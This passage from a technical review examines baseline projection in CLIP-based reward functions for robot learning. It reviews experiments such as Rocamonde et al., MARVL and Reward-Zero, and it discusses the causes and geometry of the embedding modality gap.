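which corresponds to α = 0.43. The correlation with the labels is 0.47 for the raw reward, 0.50 for full projection and 0.54 at the best weight. The improvement over full projection is small, but the peak is broad, and every α between about 0.13 and 1 beats both extremes. This resembles what Rocamonde and colleagues report of their own experience, that most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1.

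The formula also covers cases where partial projection is the wrong choice. If the shared part doesn't separate the frames at all, m_S is zero and full projection is best. If it separates them the wrong way round, as it does for images A and B, the best weight is negative. No α can produce a negative weight, so full projection is the closest available, although a subtraction with more weight on the baseline prompt than on the goal prompt could produce one. If the shared part in the example had a standard deviation of 0.010 instead of 0.025, the best weight would be 2, and the raw reward would be the best setting in the allowed range.

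The two parts need not be uncorrelated. Writing C for their covariance, the same calculation gives

k* = (m_S·V_D − m_D·C) / (m_D·V_S − m_S·C)

In the example, a correlation of −0.3 between the parts raises the best weight from 0.32 to 0.50 and lowers the best α from 0.43 to 0.29. A negative correlation can justify keeping the shared part even when it contains no information about the goal. For example, if brightening a lamp raises only the similarity to the baseline prompt, S rises and D falls by the same amount, so adding S back at full weight cancels the change.

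The embeddings of a few hundred labelled frames would give all five numbers without a training run, though a designer who chose CLIP to avoid labelling may not welcome the work. Choosing the frames is harder. If the robot is in view in every frame, the shared part may look like pure noise, and the formula would then give full projection, the setting that rewards leaving in the thought experiment. A weight that suits the frames of one policy may also not suit the frames that a later policy reaches because they score well. The collection would have to include some failures that the agent has not yet discovered, such as an empty floor or a blocked camera.

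### A sweep over α on a robot arm

Ateş and colleagues measured how α changes the reward in their cube-lifting scene. They scored the same recorded episodes with α set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They plotted the reward over time for one representative episode. For ten episodes together, they plotted it against the gripper's distance from the cube and against the cube's height.

Higher projection strengths (α) stretched the reward over a wider range but hardly changed its shape. When Ateş and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from −1 to 0, the curves lay close together. At every strength, the reward rose steadily as the gripper approached the cube. After the cube left the table, the curves only oscillated around a plateau, which they attribute to noise that varies with the view. They conclude that α mainly controls the size of the reward, and they chose 0.9 for its large range.

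Some of this agreement follows from the algebra. The raw weight is only 0.25 at α = 0.5 and falls to zero at α = 1, so the six highest settings in the sweep average nearly the same thing. Comparing the two ends is more informative, because the shared part has full weight at α = 0 and none at α = 1. If the shared part had moved independently of the difference part, those two curves would have different shapes. In this scene it must therefore have either stayed nearly constant or moved in step with the difference part.

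Both possibilities can explain the wider range. If the shared part falls as the difference part rises, it cancels some of the variation in the raw reward, so removing it widens the range. This would happen if the similarity to the baseline prompt fell by 0.03 while the similarity to the goal prompt rose by 0.01. The range could also widen if the shared part stayed constant, because the full-projection curve is steeper where an image resembles the baseline more than the goal. With g·b = 0.90 and a similarity difference of −0.05, its slope is one and a half times that of the raw reward. Negative differences are plausible because the baseline prompt mentions only the gripper, the cube and the table, so it literally describes most frames in the episode. Plotting the two similarities separately would show which explanation is right.

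Little in the scene could affect the shared part, because the cameras were fixed, the background was a neutral grey, and the lighting was tuned for contrast and stayed the same throughout. The result should not be extended to a robot that can walk to a brighter part of the room or out of the camera's view.

The stage-specific goal prompts also complicate the comparison, because the reward can jump each time the prompt changes. Rescaling a whole episode by its lowest and highest values lets these jumps set the scale. Two curves that jump at the same moments can then look alike even if they differ within a stage, where the agent needs guidance. Rescaling each stage separately would be a stricter test.

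Ateş and colleagues argue that the wider range gives the learning algorithm a stronger signal, which they describe as a better signal-to-noise ratio. But stretching a curve without changing its shape enlarges the signal and the noise equally, so the ratio stays the same. A larger reward can still matter if the algorithm has a fixed bonus for randomness, and their algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), had a small one. Their settings also include a step that brings the reward into the range from −1 to 0 before training, which would undo much of the stretching.

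These results all concern reward curves on recorded episodes. Every agent trained with the projected reward in that project used α = 0.9, so the sweep gives no evidence that 0.9 trains a better agent than 0.3. An agent trained at another strength might also have visited frames that are absent from the ten episodes. In *MARVL*, agents trained without the projection step reached the same final success but learned more slowly, which suggests that projection can help in training. However, that comparison only turns projection on or off, and the system's image encoder had also been fine-tuned. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained manipulation agents on the frozen-model reward at α = 0 and α = 1, as baselines for their own method. These runs can show which extreme is better for a task, but they don't cover intermediate strengths, where the best α would lie if the shared part carries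 some useful information and a lot of noise.

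## What experiments with baseline projection have shown

The best-known result on CLIP rewards did not use baseline projection. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their humanoid on the raw similarity reward (α = 0) for all eight main tasks: the five that reached 100%, hands on hips at 64%, and the two that stayed at 0%. Their paper can suggest otherwise, because the abstract mentions the improvement from a second prompt soon after describing the humanoid's poses, and the list of prompts includes a baseline for every pose. They tested projection separately, on two simple control problems, on kneeling, and on the three poses that had scored below 100%.

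### EPIC distance

Judging a reward by the agent it produces is slow, since it means training a humanoid for 10 million steps and then watching it. To compare many projection strengths, Rocamonde and colleagues instead used the EPIC distance (introduced in the previous section) between the CLIP reward and human labels.

The general measure, which they take from work by Gleave and colleagues in 2021, compares any two reward functions. The calculation starts by putting each function R into a canonical form:

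C(R)(x, a, x′) = R(x, a, x′) + E[γR(x′, A, X′) − R(x, a, X′) − γR(X, A, X′)]

An action a leads from state x to state x′, E denotes an average, and capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. This step removes potential-based additions to the reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved do not change which policies are optimal. The distance is again √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is now the correlation between the two canonical rewards.

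A CLIP reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so the first and last terms in the bracket cancel, and the canonical form is R(x′) minus its average. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so ρ is the ordinary correlation between reward and labels. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The correlations of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.54 in the previous section's example correspond to distances of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.48.

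With yes-or-no labels, EPIC distance measures how well a reward separates goal frames from the rest, not whether it guides an agent towards the goal. Suppose frames are spread evenly from far from the goal to fully kneeling, the closer half are labelled as kneeling, and the reward rises linearly across that range. This reward ranks every frame correctly and would be good to learn from, but its correlation with the labels is only 0.87 and its distance is 0.26. A reward of 1 for kneeling frames and 0 for all others has a distance of 0, but it gives no guidance to an agent that has never knelt.

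The distance also depends on which frames go into the calculation. Rocamonde and colleagues used evenly spread states for the simple control problems and frames from a training run for the humanoid.

### CartPole and MountainCar

For the pole-balancing task, CartPole, the goal prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline was "pole and cart". Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the angle of the pole at several projection strengths. The reward peaked at the upright position at every strength, and projection made little difference. This is unsurprising, because CartPole is a plain drawing of a cart and a pole with hardly any irrelevant variation to remove.

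Projection helped more in MountainCar, where a car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. With the original drawing, little more than a line and a simple car, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was irregular elsewhere. Rocamonde and colleagues then added textures that made the hill and the car look more realistic. With both textures and projection, the reward became well shaped, and at higher projection strengths its curve resembled the profile of the hill. That shape would suit the task because it also rewards the car for climbing the opposite slope.

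In the training experiments, agents succeeded 100% of the time in CartPole and the textured MountainCar at most projection strengths. No agent was trained successfully in the untextured MountainCar. Projection can therefore improve a signal that CLIP already provides, but it did not make a very weak signal usable. We can't tell from the success rates which strength is best, because most strengths reached the maximum in the first two environments.

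Even this modest result is hard to interpret because CLIP may not have been the agents' only source of guidance. Rocamonde and colleagues stopped episodes from ending early, and they describe a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive reward for reaching the flag. They may have used these terms only in the standard reward for checking the agents, but the CLIP-trained agents may have received them too.

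### Kneeling across four model sizes

The most favourable evidence for projection comes from the kneeling task. Rocamonde and colleagues tested four CLIP models: RN50, one of the original OpenAI models, and the larger open models ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. They computed each model's EPIC distance to human labels at several projection strengths. Projection lowered the distance for all four models, and most for the smaller ones.

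That pattern fits the algebra in the earlier sections. If a weaker model's scores contain more variation that is shared by both prompts and unrelated to kneeling, removing it improves them more. But this result comes from labelled frames, and the trained agents provide less evidence. With the largest model, the humanoid already knelt in every test episode at α = 0, so projection could not raise the success rate. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that a finer measure of success might reveal a benefit.

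The smaller models would have been a better test of projection. None of the agents trained with them knelt, and projection improved their rewards the most, so an agent that learned to kneel with projection on ViT-H-14 would have been strong evidence for the method. Rocamonde and colleagues don't report this comparison, because they give one success rate per model rather than one for each projection strength.

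A lower EPIC distance would not have guaranteed success. At α = 0, the distance fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but the success rate jumped from 0% with ViT-H-14 to 100% with ViT-bigG-14. A modest reduction in the distance might produce a similar jump, or it might not change the agent's behavior at all.

### Rerunning the failed poses

Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents with projection strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the three poses that had not fully succeeded (hands on hips, arms crossed, and standing on one leg). For each agent, the rater watched 100 episodes and sorted them into five groups by how long the robot held the pose, from not at all to the whole episode. The results at 0.2 looked comparable to those at 0, and the higher strengths did worse.

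At these four settings, the raw reward's weight is 1, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, so performance fell as the shared part of the score lost influence. One explanation is that the shared part was useful, for example because it indicated whether a recognisable robot was in view. The baseline for all three poses was "a humanoid robot", and the previous section's thought experiment showed how projection against that baseline can reward a robot for leaving the frame.

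Another possible explanation is that projection adds a large constant to the reward. In the earlier worked example, the kneeling image scores 0.27 without projection and 0.87 at α = 0.6, so with the humanoid's discount factor, holding a steady pose would give a return of about 17 per episode instead of about 5. Naik and colleagues found that such a constant can slow learning. Rocamonde and colleagues had also tuned their training settings in preliminary runs on kneeling, and those settings may not suit a reward with a different offset and spread. Subtracting the constant before training would have separated its effect from a real loss of information.

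Hands on hips is the most informative of the three poses, because its success rate of 64% was the only one that could fall much. Crossed arms and standing on one leg already had a success rate of 0%, so a decline could appear only in episodes where the robot briefly held the pose. Standing on one leg may even be impossible, because the simulated robot has round feet.

Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that projection may help small CLIP models more than large ones, or that its improvements may be too small to show in the trained agents. They did not pursue the question because the human ratings cost too much.

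### How much these tests can support

One of the authors rated all the humanoid videos, and an author also labelled the frames for the EPIC distances. They used written criteria. For kneeling, both knees must touch the floor and the robot must not be losing its balance. That rule is easy to apply, but whether a robot's hands rest on the base of its hips or slightly above depends more on the rater's judgment, and the hands-on-hips pose matters most in the comparison of projection strengths. A second rater who did not know which strength had produced each video would have made the decline more convincing. The authors call their protocol very basic and possibly biased.

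The small number of training runs is a larger problem. Reinforcement learning often gives different results when only the random seed changes. For the main tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four seeds and kept the saved agent with the highest CLIP reward. They used two seeds to compare model sizes. The 100 episodes behind each success rate show how consistently one selected agent behaves, but they are little guide to what another training run would produce. If a different seed could have lowered the success rate on the "hands on hips" task from 64% to 40%, the difference between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 might be due to chance.

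The labelled kneeling frames are also limited because they all come from one training run with the largest model, the run with the highest CLIP reward. They show the states an agent passed through as it learned to kneel successfully. An agent trained on a smaller model would visit other states, including mistaken poses that the model scores highly. The collection probably contains few of those states, so the EPIC distances probably make the smaller models look safer to optimise than they are. If projection creates an incentive that the raw reward lacks, such as leaving the frame, frames from a run that never explored that option cannot show it either.

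Rocamonde and colleagues claim that most intermediate values of α are better than 0 or 1. The kneeling distances support the comparison with 0, but only for one pose and one set of frames. In CartPole, α hardly mattered, and in the textured MountainCar, most strengths reached 100%. On the failed poses, where agents were trained at several strengths and had room to improve, none of the three intermediate values helped and two did harm. The reruns stopped at 0.6, so they don't test the comparison with 1. The claim is plausible for scoring frames, but these experiments give little support for applying it to training agents.

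### Projecting the images as well

*MARVL*, the 2026 robot-arm system, provides the fullest later test. It uses eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation problems such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, and it splits each task into stages. Its projection operator, P_d, multiplies a vector by the same matrix P as before, built from a direction d. The difference lies in what it projects. For the text, d runs from a baseline such as "robot arm" to a stage description such as "robot press button", and the operator acts on the embedding of the stage description. For the images, d runs from s₀, the embedding of the starting frame, to the embedding of a picture of the finished stage. The projected image is

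s′ = s₀ + P_d(s − s₀)

and the basic reward is the cosine between s′ and the projected text. *MARVL* sets α to 0.8.

Projecting the images along their own direction at full strength makes s′ equal to s₀ + c·d, where c is the frame's position along the line from the starting image (c = 0) to the goal image (c = 1). The current frame then affects the reward only through c, which is computed without the text. The text determines only how the reward varies with c. At α = 0.8, a fifth of the perpendicular part remains, so the text still has some direct influence on which frames score well, but much of the measurement of progress comes from comparing images with each other.

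It also requires a goal picture for every stage, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues needed only two sentences. In the main experiments, people collected these pictures by hand from the simulator. In a variant, one model wrote the stages and another generated the pictures. Agents trained this way often learned faster than those with hand-collected pictures, but their progress fluctuated more.

### *MARVL*'s signal-to-noise argument

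*MARVL* argues in an appendix that projection should make the reward more reliable. It splits the change since the start of a stage into c·d, which it calls the signal, and a remainder perpendicular to d, which it calls the noise. Projection keeps the signal and multiplies the noise by 1 − α. The signal-to-noise ratio compares squared lengths, so it improves by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², which is 25 at α = 0.8.

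The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how the argument defines signal and noise. The argument assumes that c rises with real progress on average. It counts any movement of the embedding along d as signal, even if that movement has nothing to do with the task. If the lamp is brighter in the goal picture than in the starting picture, then brightening the lamp moves the frame towards the goal, and projection preserves that change in full. Any useful information in the perpendicular part counts as noise. *MARVL* acknowledges that the assumption about c can fail on a long task, where a necessary intermediate step may look unlike the goal, and it splits tasks into stages for this reason.

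The appendix also offers an explanation for why the raw reward sometimes falls while the robot is making progress. In its derivation, the noise is perpendicular to the text embedding, so it doesn't affect the dot product, but it lengthens the image embedding, and the cosine divides by that length. This explanation works only if the length of the embeddings can vary. Once image embeddings have length one, the divisor is always 1, and a change perpendicular to the text leaves the raw reward unchanged. The raw reward then falls during real progress only when some change in the image has a component along the text, and a factor of 25 in the embedding as a whole doesn't measure that component.

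Even without noise, a rising c does not guarantee a rising reward. *MARVL* derives the condition

cos(d, g′) > cos(s′, g′)·cos(s′, d)

where g′ is the projected text embedding, and argues that a good image-text model will satisfy it. For unit-length frame embeddings the condition is strictest at the goal itself. There it reduces to a simple check: the starting frame's similarity to the text must be smaller than the goal frame's similarity to the text multiplied by the similarity between the two frames. If the goal frame scores 0.25 and the two frames have a similarity of 0.95, the starting frame must score below 0.2375. Otherwise the fully projected reward peaks before the robot finishes, much as the text-only version can peak before an image reaches the goal prompt. A designer can test this with the two pictures and the sentence before training anything.

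*MARVL* supports the argument with recorded successful episodes, in which the raw reward fluctuates and the projected reward rises steadily. The measure of progress is defined as 0 at the starting picture and 1 at the goal picture, so any successful episode must begin low and end high. The steady rise in between is real evidence, but only about successful episodes. It doesn't show what reward an arm would get if it strayed into an unhelpful position that resembles the goal picture.

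### What happened when *MARVL* removed the projection

The training experiments are more informative than the curves. In the main ablation, which removes one component at a time, agents without projection reached the same final success but took clearly longer. Another test varied α on the drawer-opening task. Agents at α = 0 learned more slowly and finished with lower success, while a very high α made the results vary more between runs. Intermediate values were the most reliable.

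The two accounts of final success conflict, possibly because they cover different tasks, but both report that projection sped up learning. The drawer test is the clearest support so far from trained agents for choosing an intermediate projection strength, though it covered only one task and used *MARVL*'s version of the method. The ablation removes the text and image projections together, so it cannot show whether the text projection, the part that resembles the original method, contributed anything.

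Three other features affect how far the result carries over to a frozen CLIP model. *MARVL* fine-tuned its image encoder on 500 pictures of the robot from several viewpoints, to make the embeddings less sensitive to viewpoint. It also kept the task's own reward of 1 for success and added the CLIP-based reward with a weight of 0.05. An agent could therefore eventually learn the task even with a mediocre CLIP signal, which may be why the unprojected agents usually caught up.

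The third feature is a gate on the score. *MARVL* passes each cosine r̃ through

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(r̃ − θ)))

with κ = 100, where θ is a threshold that 97% of the scores in the first 10,000 steps fall below. A score 0.01 above the threshold becomes 0.73, and one 0.03 above it becomes 0.95. If projection stretches the scores without changing their order, the gate turns the stretch into a sharper distinction between frames. Some of the faster learning could come from that, and a steeper gate on the unprojected score might have had a similar effect.

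*MARVL* criticises the original projection as too inflexible for complex tasks but does not compare its own method with it. It compares against an agent that gets only the task reward, one that gets the hand-written dense reward, and three other methods. The results therefore show that *MARVL* as a whole works well on these tasks, but not whether projecting images works better than projecting with two sentences.

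### Using the first frame as the baseline

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, also use an image as the baseline, but they subtract a similarity instead of projecting. Their score for a frame is

Φ = 0.7·(s·g) − 0.3·(s·s₀)

where s₀ is the embedding of the episode's first frame. They write the weight 0.7 as α, but it has nothing to do with projection strength. The second term is a penalty for looking like the start.

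This differs from the first-frame correction in *Language Reward Modulation*, which shifts every reward in an episode by the same constant. Here the penalty changes from frame to frame, and any visible change reduces it. If a frame's similarity to the start drops from 1.0 to 0.9, the score rises by 0.03, the same as if its similarity to the goal had risen by 0.043. Knocking an object off the table could produce that increase as easily as opening the drawer. The first frame is a good baseline for removing whatever stays the same in the scene, but comparing against it does not separate progress from other changes.

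Zhang and colleagues tested the score on a small set of frames from ManiSkill, a robot simulator. They used five tasks, including opening a drawer, walking a four-legged robot to a target, and inserting a peg into a hole. They phrased each goal as a finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". They took six successful episodes, two of them for the drawer, and picked four frames from each, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. A good score should rise at each of the 18 steps between consecutive frames.

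With a small CLIP model, the reward was positive on 13 of the 18 steps, or 72%. In the best alternative, a larger model wrote a caption and a text encoder compared it with the goal. That reward was positive on 12 steps, and a difference of one step is not evidence that either approach is better. The 95% confidence interval for the CLIP result is about 49% to 87%, but this treats the steps as independent and so understates the uncertainty. The score rose at every step in only two of the six episodes.

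The penalty also makes parts of the test easier. The first frame is perfectly similar to itself, so it receives the largest possible penalty, and every later frame has an advantage over it. Zhang and colleagues report that the score detected the jump from 0% to 100% in all six episodes. If the final frame has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, the penalty shrinks by 0.015, which is enough to pass their threshold of 0.001 even when similarity to the goal falls by almost 0.02. The first step of each episode has the same advantage, and these make up six of the 18 steps. If the score passed all six, it was right on seven of the remaining 12.

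Zhang and colleagues call the penalty practically beneficial, but they do not report a comparison with it switched off, which would show how much it contributes. Their ablations vary only the size of a completion bonus and how often the agent queries CLIP. Their training runs can't isolate the penalty's effect either, because they add the whole mechanism to a hand-written reward. The four-legged robot reached its target more often with this combination than with the hand-written reward alone.

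The bonus may have been inactive in those runs. It is meant to switch on as Φ approaches a threshold, which is 0.7 by default. A CLIP similarity of 0.3 to the goal and 0.8 to the first frame would give a Φ of −0.03, and the default formula would produce less than a thousandth of the full bonus. Either the training runs used other settings or the agents learned mostly from the rest of the score.

### Larger systems that include projection

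Baseline projection is one of several components in the cube-lifting system of Ateş and colleagues, in which a learned manager chooses the current stage of the task and a worker moves the arm. Their simulated Fetch arm grasped and lifted the cube in about 98% of 1,000 test episodes with random starting positions. When a fixed rule replaced the manager, the same worker succeeded in 94% of episodes, though their discussion gives 84% for what appears to be the same comparison. An agent without this two-level structure reached 89%, and one trained with a single prompt for the whole task reached 0%.

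Those comparisons test the stages and the manager. The single-prompt agent is the most relevant here, because Ateş and colleagues say that it differs only in its prompts, which implies that it kept the projected reward. If so, projection with one goal prompt was useless on this task, and the improvement came from dividing the task into stages. The system also includes six cameras, a curriculum that begins with the gripper close to the cube, a bonus for success, and a rule that uses the simulator's exact distances to choose or teach the stages. No agent was trained without projection, so projection's contribution to the 98% could be large, zero or negative.

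Agents trained on a projected reward have also failed completely at some tasks. In a non-peer-reviewed 2025 report for a Stanford course, three students trained agents on a projected CLIP reward in several small environments. The agents solved CartPole but had a success rate of 0% in Minigrid, where a triangle must travel to a green square, and in Taxi, where a cab collects and delivers a passenger on a grid. The students mapped the Minigrid reward and found that the goal square had the highest score, but the other squares scored between about 0.53 and 0.58, too close together to show the agent which way to go. Such a reward can separate goal frames from non-goal frames well and still not help the agent learn, as with the yes-or-no reward described under EPIC distance. The report gives no result for the raw reward in Minigrid or Taxi, so the reward may have lacked a useful signal even before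 projection.

A direct comparison with "baseline projection" may test a different formula. *DriveMind* (2025), a driving system, lists the method of Rocamonde and colleagues among the methods it is compared with, and writes the reward as (s − b)·(g − b). With unit-length embeddings this equals Δ + (1 − g·b), the similarity difference plus a constant. It has no adjustable strength and no point past which a better match lowers the reward, so it is equivalent to the subtraction method. Neither a good nor a poor result for that formula would be evidence about partial projection.

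### Which comparisons isolate the projection

An experiment isolates the effect of projection only if it changes α and nothing else. The CartPole and MountainCar tests, the kneeling distances and the reruns of the failed poses all do this. *MARVL*'s ablation and drawer test isolate projection within *MARVL*, although they combine the text and image versions and use a fine-tuned encoder. The 98% on the Fetch task, the 72% in *Reward-Zero* and the students' failures do not isolate projection, and the headline humanoid results did not use it.

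Tests that isolate the effect of projection have different results depending on what they measure. On previously collected frames, projection usually improves the reward or leaves it about the same. For agents trained with a frozen CLIP model and two sentences, Rocamonde and colleagues found no clear gain in success at any projection strength and some losses at strengths of 0.4 and 0.6. The one clear benefit in training was faster learning in *MARVL*, with a version that also used a picture of the goal.

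## The modality gap and what causes it

Baseline projection uses the difference between two sentence embeddings, whereas the modality gap is a general separation between text and image embeddings. The gap is so wide that a photograph usually lies closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named the gap and gave it a simple measure. Take n images with embeddings x_i and their captions with embeddings y_i. The gap vector is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding,

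h = (1/n) Σ x_i − (1/n) Σ y_i

and its length ‖h‖ is the size of the gap. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, the gap on 5,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, is 0.82. By comparison, two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart.

### Why a matching caption scores only about 0.3

Because the embeddings have length one, the cosine of a matching pair is 1 − ½‖x − y‖². The average squared distance within matching pairs splits into two parts:

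average of ‖x_i − y_i‖² = ‖h‖² + average of ‖x_i − y_i − h‖²

The last term can't be negative, so a gap of 0.82 limits the average cosine of matching pairs to 1 − ½·0.82², or about 0.66. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) reports that matching pairs in MSCOCO are 1.18 apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.30. The gap therefore explains about half of the shortfall from 1, and differences that vary from pair to pair explain the rest.

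A cosine of 0.30 is still enough to pick out the right caption, because wrong captions score lower. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. The average cosine within a group is roughly the squared length of its mean, so these figures and the gap of 0.82 imply a cosine of about 0.15 between an image and a random caption. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all the figures describe the same embeddings. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the true caption's lead of 0.15 gives it e^15, or about 3 million, times the weight of a random caption. Even 32,767 wrong captions of average similarity would together have only about 1% of the true caption's weight, so moving the true pair closer would hardly lower the loss.

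This explains why CLIP can work with a gap, but not how the gap arises.

### Narrow cones before training

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the two encoders before training. A neural network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so any two embeddings point in similar directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. The cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise, so the data can't be the cause. It nearly vanished in simple networks without non-linear activation functions, which suggests those functions produce it.

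The direction of the cone that a network's embeddings occupy depends on its random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues randomly initialised the same network 25 times and fed it the same data, they got 25 distinct cones. CLIP's image and text encoders start with different random weights, so their embeddings occupy different cones before training.

To explain why training doesn't then bring them together, Liang and colleagues shifted the trained embeddings along h, rescaled them to length one, and recomputed the contrastive loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap no longer raised the loss. In a small simulation with six pairs on a sphere, closing the gap raised the loss only when some images lay closer to the wrong caption than to their own.

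They also trained small CLIP models from scratch to test how much the starting position matters. With ordinary initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the final gap, but more than half of the usual gap appeared even when the embeddings started close together. A gap can form without the cones, so Liang and colleagues understate the effect of training when they say that the contrastive loss "preserves" the gap.

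### A gap between two image encoders

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the other suspected causes. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and paired each of 2,048 photographs with itself, so there was only one modality and no pair could be mismatched. Before training, they shifted the two sets of embeddings to overlap, and then they trained the model until the loss reached zero.

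After training, a linear classifier identified which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy, up from 50% (chance) at the start. Fahim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. They point out that the loss pushes each image away from the wrong captions but has no term that pushes images away from each other, so the images and the captions can each stay bunched in a small part of the space.

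However, the distance between the two means was only 0.06. The paper's formula squares this distance, so 0.06 may correspond to about 0.24 on Liang and colleagues' scale, still far below 0.82. In a space with 512 dimensions, two clouds can be perfectly separable even if their means almost coincide. The experiment shows that contrastive training separates the clouds even without a difference in modality, but it doesn't explain why the means in CLIP are so far apart.

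The gap also depends on the number of embedding dimensions. When Fahim and colleagues trained three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 real image-caption pairs, the image and text embeddings started apart and then merged.

### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to an information imbalance between images and captions. A photograph of a dog on a beach also shows the weather, the dog's collar and the people in the background, while its caption may mention only the dog and the beach. The image doesn't show which details the caption will include, so the image encoder can't match the text embedding exactly. Once matching pairs are as close as this uncertainty allows, the loss can fall further only by moving non-matching images and captions apart. Because the loss compares images only with captions, this can move the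 image embeddings as a group away from the text embeddings.

To test this, Schrodi and colleagues built a set of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They kept the images fixed and changed how many attributes the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes. With captions that named every attribute, training closed even a large initial gap, which is strong evidence against the cones as the main cause.

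The same pattern held for real photographs. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million images and captions from the web, using full captions, half of each caption, or a quarter. Fuller captions gave a smaller gap. They then trained the full-caption model further on the quarter captions. The gap grew much more when they held the temperature fixed than when they let it change. They conclude that uncertainty about the caption can show up as either a higher temperature or a wider gap.

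In both the digit and paired-photograph experiments, the two inputs carried the same information, but only the digits lost their gap. The results disagree less when we compare the means. Pairing an image with itself creates no information imbalance, and the means in that experiment did end up close together, although the two clouds of embeddings remained separable.

### The effect of temperature

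Mager, Nassar and Hansen ran a similar test at a range of temperatures in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the mean outputs of the two encoders ended up 0.75 apart. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07, and it stayed about the same at higher temperatures. Over the same range, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders apart fell from 100% to about chance.

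Their analysis of the loss explains the role of temperature. With c_ij again the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i approaches the following as the temperature τ approaches zero:

(max_j c_ij − c_ii) / τ

The loss is zero when the true caption ranks first. When a wrong caption ranks first, the loss is the difference between its cosine and the true caption's, divided by a very small number. If some errors are unavoidable, the model can reduce the loss from them by shrinking all the differences between cosines, without changing any ranking. The captions then form a tight cluster at a distance from the image, with matching cosines well below 1 and non-matching ones well above 0.

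This depends strongly on the temperature. Suppose each image has one correct and one wrong caption, and their scores always differ by 0.05. Halving the differences lowers the loss on images that the model gets wrong and raises it on those it gets right. At τ = 0.01, the loss on a wrong image falls from about 5.0 to 2.6, while the loss on a correct image rises by only 0.07. Halving therefore lowers the average loss if the model gets more than about 3% of images wrong. At τ = 0.1, it does so only if the error rate exceeds about 41%.

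Mager and colleagues also changed the loss so that some of an image's negative examples were other images. Moving the two sets of embeddings apart then no longer makes an image less similar to all its negatives at once. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap between the digit encoders fell from 0.75 to 0.09.

These results support the explanation that the contrastive loss causes the gap when the temperature is low, and they show that a gap can form without different starting cones or different modalities. They do not rule out a role for missing information. The analysis assumes unavoidable errors, and captions that omit half of what is in the picture are an obvious source. Even the two copies of each digit differed, because Mager and colleagues had separately rotated each copy, cropped it and added noise. By contrast, Fahim and colleagues used identical images and trained until no errors remained,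 and their means hardly separated. Most plausibly, the low temperature and the one-sided comparisons allow a gap to form, and errors, including those caused by sparse captions, mean that the gap lowers the loss. The different starting cones make the gap larger.

### One vector, a few coordinates or two shapes

For someone correcting a frozen model, the form of the gap matters more than its cause. If every image embedding differed from its caption's embedding by the same vector h, subtracting h from the image embeddings would remove the gap. Zhang and colleagues claim that a constant vector approximates the gap, particularly for averages over a class of objects, and that this vector is orthogonal to the differences within each modality.

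Their measurements support the claim better for classes than for single pairs. For MSCOCO classes, the average difference between image and text had a cosine of 0.94 with the overall gap, compared with 0.70 for single pairs. Since 0.70 squared is 0.49, only about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption lies along the common direction, which agrees with the calculation from the cosines above. Subtracting h from every image would shorten the typical distance within a pair only from 1.18 to about 0.85. A reward is closer to the single-pair case because it scores one frame against one sentence.

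The evidence for orthogonality is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the mean from each image embedding, took the cosine between the result and the gap vector, and reported an average of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Mean-subtracted embeddings average to zero along any direction, so the 0.00 was almost guaranteed and only the standard deviation is informative. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, the expected standard deviation is about 0.04. Images therefore vary at least as much along the gap as along a typical direction, and possibly somewhat more.

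A later experiment tests the orthogonality of the captions more directly. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, took the average position of the images along the main gap direction and subtracted it from every image embedding. If v is that direction and β the average position, the score of caption t changes from x·t to

x·t − β(v·t)

An average of 27% of the predictions changed across three encoders and five sets of labelled images, so the captions clearly differ in their position v·t along the gap. If they all had the same position, every score would have changed by the same amount and the best caption would have stayed the best. An offset that is constant for all images therefore favours some captions over others.

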